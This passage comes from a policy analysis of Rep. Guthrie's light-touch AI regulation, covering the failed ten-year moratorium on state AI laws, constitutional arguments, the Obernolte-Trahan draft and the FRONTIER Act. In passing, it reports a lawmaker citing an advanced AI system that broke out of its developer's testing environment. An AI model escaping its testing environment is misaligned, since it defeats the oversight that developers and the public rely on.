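Guthrie favors light-touch regulation of AI, in which lawmakers identify a specific harm, check whether existing law covers it and, if it does not, write a narrow rule to fill the gap. Companies do not need a regulator's permission before they release a product. Guthrie still wants some regulation. In a statement John Joyce read for him in May, he rejected a "wild-west-type regulatory environment", and he later told the witnesses that the right amount of regulation "is not zero".

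His model is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025 with Guthrie beside him. It requires social media platforms to remove sexual images published without a person's consent, whether real or made with AI, within two days of the victim's request. The House had passed it 409 to 2.

The law suits its subject well because the harm is obvious and the victim usually knows who or what to complain about. Other harms are harder to see. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, pointed out that people often don't know when AI has helped decide on their loan or job interview. Applicants who can't tell that software rejected them are unlikely to bring lawmakers the evidence for a narrow law, so a general duty to disclose the use of AI may have to come first.

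Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, supported the act but noted that it helps only after someone has published the images. Kak added that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. A ban on enforcing state AI laws could therefore remove the kind of narrow laws that Guthrie praises.

Guthrie's position is also broader than his favorite example suggests. In the essay, he calls for one comprehensive national privacy law, so that people's protections do not change when they cross a state line, and he connects this to the vast amounts of data used to train language models. Such a law would regulate data, one of the main ingredients of AI, across the whole economy. Pallone also wants privacy legislation, as the "bedrock" of AI regulation, and would limit how much data companies may collect. Guthrie warned in April against legislating on privacy in a "heavy-handed way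 that stifles innovation". Both want Congress to protect privacy, but they probably disagree about how much companies should have to give up.

He also supports new rules for children. He writes in the essay that "modern challenges require modern protections", and his committee took up bills on children's privacy and safety the day before the April hearing.

### Which protections would have survived

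Light-touch regulation depends on existing law being good enough for most purposes. On 16 May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the moratorium, which they said would remove protections their states already had. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, listed some of these at the hearing, including laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters and algorithms that set rents.

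In Privacy Daily's *House Republican*, Jay Obernolte responded to the attorneys general that states could still enforce general laws that did not target AI, a point he repeated at the hearing. He called their argument on this point "spurious".

Obernolte's reply covers general laws, but most of the laws Castor listed target AI or algorithms. By his own test, states would have lost the power to enforce those laws, except any that the later exemption for criminal penalties saved. The literal wording of the main exemption also left general laws less safe than he said. So the attorneys general were right that the moratorium would have removed protections, even if its drafters meant to spare ordinary fraud law.

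Thierer argued that general law would be enough, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's statement that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws already apply to AI. Kak replied that people would have to rely on slow, expensive lawsuits, and that by then some harms can no longer be remedied.

One of her examples weakens her argument. Amazon had stored children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers indefinitely and, she said, justified this by their value for AI, but federal authorities reached a settlement with the company under an existing children's privacy law. Her other example is much stronger. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A lawsuit may compensate his family and deter other companies, but a rule on how chatbots treat children might have protected him.

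After the moratorium failed, Congress considered the idea again in November 2025, and 36 of the attorneys general signed a new letter against it, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

### Trust, adoption and the purpose of the race

Some conservatives think Guthrie's allies have misjudged how to beat China. Dorsey (2025) argues in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the Heritage Foundation, that the country whose people use AI will win, which is close to Guthrie's own pillar of deployment. She writes, citing Census data, that only about 10 percent of American businesses had adopted AI. In China, 83 percent of people saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Unlike China, America can't force people to use AI and has to persuade them.

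Dorsey concludes that Congress should pass federal standards first, then override conflicting state laws. She relies on surveys for evidence, including one in which 81 percent of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use.

Poll answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and many people use products they distrust. Compulsion also doesn't easily explain why so many people in China say they like AI. Still, her argument seriously weakens the case for the moratorium. If trust speeds up adoption even a little, removing state protections without replacing them could slow the deployment that Guthrie wants. Her argument weakens the case for light-touch regulation much less, provided federal rules are in place before the state protections are removed.

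Kak went further and questioned what the race is for. She told the May hearing that the race should deliver "victories first and foremost to the American people", with the best products of their kind and companies that compete on merit. She cited automated systems that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud.

Guthrie would agree that AI should benefit Americans, and his essay lists many benefits, from safer cars to less paperwork for doctors. He seems to expect these to follow if American companies stay ahead, while Kak thinks that companies left alone will often profit at the public's expense. A law requiring someone to check a fraud detection system before it accuses people might delay that system by several months. Guthrie has a reason to regret the delay, but he can't decide whether the check is worth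 the delay by appealing to competition with China.

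## The argument that Congress should set the rules

Someone has to decide how much delay a safeguard is worth, and Guthrie thinks it should be Congress. His case for this, and for the moratorium, combines three claims:

- AI is interstate commerce, so it is a matter for Congress.
- States should stop enforcing their AI laws until Congress has written national rules.
- Congress will write those rules.

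The moratorium needed all three. Someone who accepts only the claim about commerce can support a national AI law and still oppose the moratorium.

### Congress's power over AI

Guthrie said at the Media Institute luncheon on 24 June 2025 that AI regulation fell to his committee under the Commerce Clause and that it needed a national standard, Blume reported. Jay Obernolte had cited Article 1 of the Constitution, which contains the clause, at the May markup.

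The argument has strong legal support. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because growing it could affect the national market. Congress's power to regulate a chatbot that a company sells online in every state is much clearer.

But the Commerce Clause doesn't require Congress to act, and it leaves states a good deal of room to regulate until Congress does. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. Congress may therefore take over the regulation of AI because AI crosses state lines, but that doesn't mean the states were wrong to regulate it.

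According to Privacy Daily, a group of Democratic state lawmakers led by Katie Fry Hester of Maryland and Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia called the bill "far, far too broad" and cited the Tenth Amendment. The amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The argument is weak as a general objection, because the Constitution does give Congress power over interstate commerce.

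A narrower version of the constitutional objection is more serious. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. It held that Congress may override state law only by regulating private actors, not by giving orders to state legislatures. The moratorium barred states from enforcing certain laws but set no rules for AI companies, so it looked similar to the law in *Murphy*.

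The moratorium's defenders had a decent reply. In the same opinion, the Court approved of a 1978 law that forbids states to regulate airline fares and routes, reasoning that the law in substance gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules. The moratorium arguably gave AI companies a similar right for ten years. This argument would probably have been enough to justify overriding state laws on private companies, but it fits much less well with a law like Kentucky's, which governs how the state's own agencies use AI.

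One argument against Congress using its power is that states can test different rules. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country", and people have since called the states laboratories of democracy. The idea suits AI in one respect, since nobody yet knows which rules work. Colorado's difficulties with its AI Act were confined to that state and gave other legislatures a reason to be careful.

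Brandeis's condition does not always hold, though. If a developer retrains a model to satisfy California, people in Kentucky will probably get the retrained model too. But an employer in Denver can follow Colorado's rules on hiring software without changing anything for applicants in Ohio. The case for state experiments is therefore stronger for laws on how people use AI than for laws on how companies build it.

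### Stopping the states first

In June 2025 Guthrie described the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to set federal standards. He said at a Semafor event on 11 June that he wanted "enough time for us to get a bill" (Mueller, 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*). At the luncheon two weeks later, he answered critics in the states by saying, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing."

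That may have been his intention, but the moratorium contained neither federal rules nor a deadline for writing any. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in July 2026 that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the hearing on 21 May that Republicans were "putting the cart before the horse", because the committee had approved the moratorium before it had a framework.

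Republicans replied that the groundwork existed. Adam Thierer reminded the hearing that the bipartisan House AI Task Force had published a 273-page report with 85 recommendations in December 2024. But Frank Pallone, in a statement that Kim Schrier read for him, said the report's chapter on preemption found both benefits and drawbacks, recommended that Congress study the matter, and advised that any preemption be precise in its definitions and scope. The moratorium came without that study and did not define "regulating". This is especially awkward for Obernolte, who had co-led the task force.

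Obernolte had a better argument for acting early. He told the hearing that states had passed privacy laws before Congress did, now felt "a creative ownership" over them, and had become the main opponents of a federal privacy standard. He did not want the same to happen with AI. His concern has some basis. In 2022 Nancy Pelosi of California, then Speaker, withheld her support from a federal privacy bill because she thought it protected people less than her state's law did. But the argument supports a pause on new laws better than a ban on enforcing existing ones, because the sponsors of those laws already had something to defend.

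Other supporters cited precedents. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. The investor Marc Bhargava recalled that states had passed a patchwork of internet laws before Congress adopted a national framework in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Because legislators wrote common rules in both cases, these precedents support a national standard but offer little support for a long period without one.

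Congress could have made the ban take effect when the federal rules did, or expire after a year or two if no rules had passed. Either would have fit Guthrie's talk of "enough time" better than a fixed ten years.

### Whether Congress would act

At the May markup, Guthrie said Congress had to do "our work" on AI in a bipartisan way, and added, "I'm not saying we have, but we're hopefully going to find a solution."

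Lori Trahan thought the moratorium would make a solution less likely. She told the hearing that supporters expected the ban to motivate Congress, but that the fate of the 2024 privacy bill gave reason for doubt. Members of both parties on the committee had written that bill together. According to Trahan, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and majority leader, Steve Scalise, killed it once large technology companies began lobbying against it. Guthrie did not chair the committee then and was not responsible for the failure, but Johnson and Scalise would also decide whether an AI bill reached the House floor.

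Obernolte replied that nobody wanted the pause to last ten years. He would have liked it to last "months, not years", but he said a long ban would show everyone that they "need to be motivated to come to the table".

The moratorium would have put pressure on the people who were already asking Congress to regulate AI. They would have lost the states as an alternative. Companies that prefer few rules would already have had what they wanted and could have waited. Without a moratorium, those companies have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones.

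The Internet Tax Freedom Act, Thierer's model for the moratorium, also gives some reason for doubt. Congress extended the act's original three-year ban on taxing internet access several times and made it permanent in 2016. That suited lawmakers who wanted no such taxes, but it shows that a temporary ban can easily outlast its original term.

Events after the Senate vote mostly support Trahan's argument. With state laws still in force, she and Obernolte produced a draft in June 2026 that traded federal rules for limited preemption. However, AI had also become more alarming, which added to the pressure from state laws. When they introduced a bill in July, their cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

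Congress as a whole still did not act. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Later that month, Everett and Gold reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). After a White House meeting with AI executives, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

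Congress had passed no general AI law by early December 2026. Ted Lieu told The Hill (2026) in July that he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term, which was a little unfair because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers sexual images made with AI. If the moratorium had become law in July 2025 and Congress had moved no faster, states would have been unable to enforce most of their AI laws for 17 months, with no national standard in their place.

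### Opposition within his own party

The moratorium failed in the Senate because Republicans turned against it. Some objected on principle. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the ban, called the ban a violation of states' rights and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the 17 Republican governors who opposed it. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, warned Guthrie's committee that the provision could break the Byrd rule.

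Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, objected mainly because she wanted Congress to pass federal protections, including a children's online safety bill, before it stopped states from protecting their citizens. Castor, a Democrat, had said much the same.

Guthrie conceded at the Semafor event that "we didn't socialize" the measure among Republican members as much as he would have liked. According to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, he had quickly won over top leaders in the House, the Senate and the White House before the measure met resistance in his own caucus.

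At the luncheon on 24 June he was less apologetic, saying the moratorium had been in the package from the beginning and should not have surprised anyone. The two remarks are compatible, but he had released the text only two days before the markup. More preparation might have prevented Greene's complaint, but it would not have helped much with Blackburn or the governors, who understood the proposal and disliked it.

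### From ten years to "don't count out"

Guthrie did not insist on a ten-year moratorium. On 11 June he predicted that the Senate would choose "some kind of different timeframe", and he declined to "draw a red line" on changes to the AI language. He also said he wanted a bipartisan bill "because we need stability". Stability is a good reason to involve both parties, but his own party tried to pass the moratorium without Democrats, and a later majority could have repealed it the same way.

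After the Senate vote, Guthrie kept calling for a national framework in his essay for the Hatch Foundation. Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Attempts to legislate preemption fell short because members of both parties defended state authority, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order in December directing two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to recommend a law that would set a national standard and preempt state AI laws.

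The order could not do this by itself. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress. Guthrie's Commerce Clause argument also implies that Congress must act, because the clause gives the power to regulate interstate commerce to Congress, not the president.

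The White House published its national AI framework on 20 March 2026. Guthrie joined Johnson, Scalise and two other committee chairmen in a statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), that called it a critical step and said Congress "must take action". According to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, the proposal covers children, creators, censorship and communities' say over data centers, and would overrule most state AI regulation. Democrats thought it left out labor, privacy, transparency and a serious role for the states.

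On 1 July, Guthrie said that Congress needed a workable framework by the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). The proposal was almost certainly Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Guthrie had not endorsed its text, but he was now willing to start from a bill that overrode far fewer state laws than the moratorium and imposed real duties on AI companies.

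### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

For three years, the June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not affect state laws on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. The draft also covers incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification of developers' safety work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

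Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and would also override a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data.

Because the draft treats development and deployment differently, it would probably leave in place much of Colorado's AI Act, which governs the use of AI in decisions about people and best fits Guthrie's complaint about a patchwork. The draft would replace the three frontier laws, even though they bind a few large companies and have been growing more alike.

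The line between rules on developing a model and rules that apply after its release is also hard to draw. A state rule on how a chatbot must treat children applies after release, but a company may have to retrain the model to obey it. Critics feared that companies would use such overlaps to widen the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn the floor that state laws now provide into a federal ceiling. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

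On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this took only seven weeks. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill bases developers' duties on their size and creates a uniform national standard on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, praised it as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to Guthrie's committee and the Science Committee.

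A later revision of the FRONTIER Act removed much of that uniformity. The publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that, by early December, the revised bill set no binding federal safety standards and left stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| The moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
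| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Aims to prevent differing state rules on catastrophic risk | Uniform rules on transparency, auditing and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by December 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | A regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |

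The revision answers Castor's objection, since no state would lose a stronger protection. But it would not give Guthrie the single standard he has asked for since May 2025, because New York could still require more than Congress does, and developers would have to check its law.

### The midterms and the chairmanship

Guthrie probably has little time left to shape the bill. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that Democrats won the midterm elections. The majority party chairs House committees, so Guthrie will very probably lose his chairmanship when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Pallone, as the senior Democrat, is the obvious successor. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse then unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

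Trahan told reporters in June that something needed to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Other Democrats had less reason to hurry, because a House majority would give them more leverage over any deal. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan bargain even with all three branches of the federal government involved. After the midterms, Democrats can ask for much more than Guthrie offered them in 2025.
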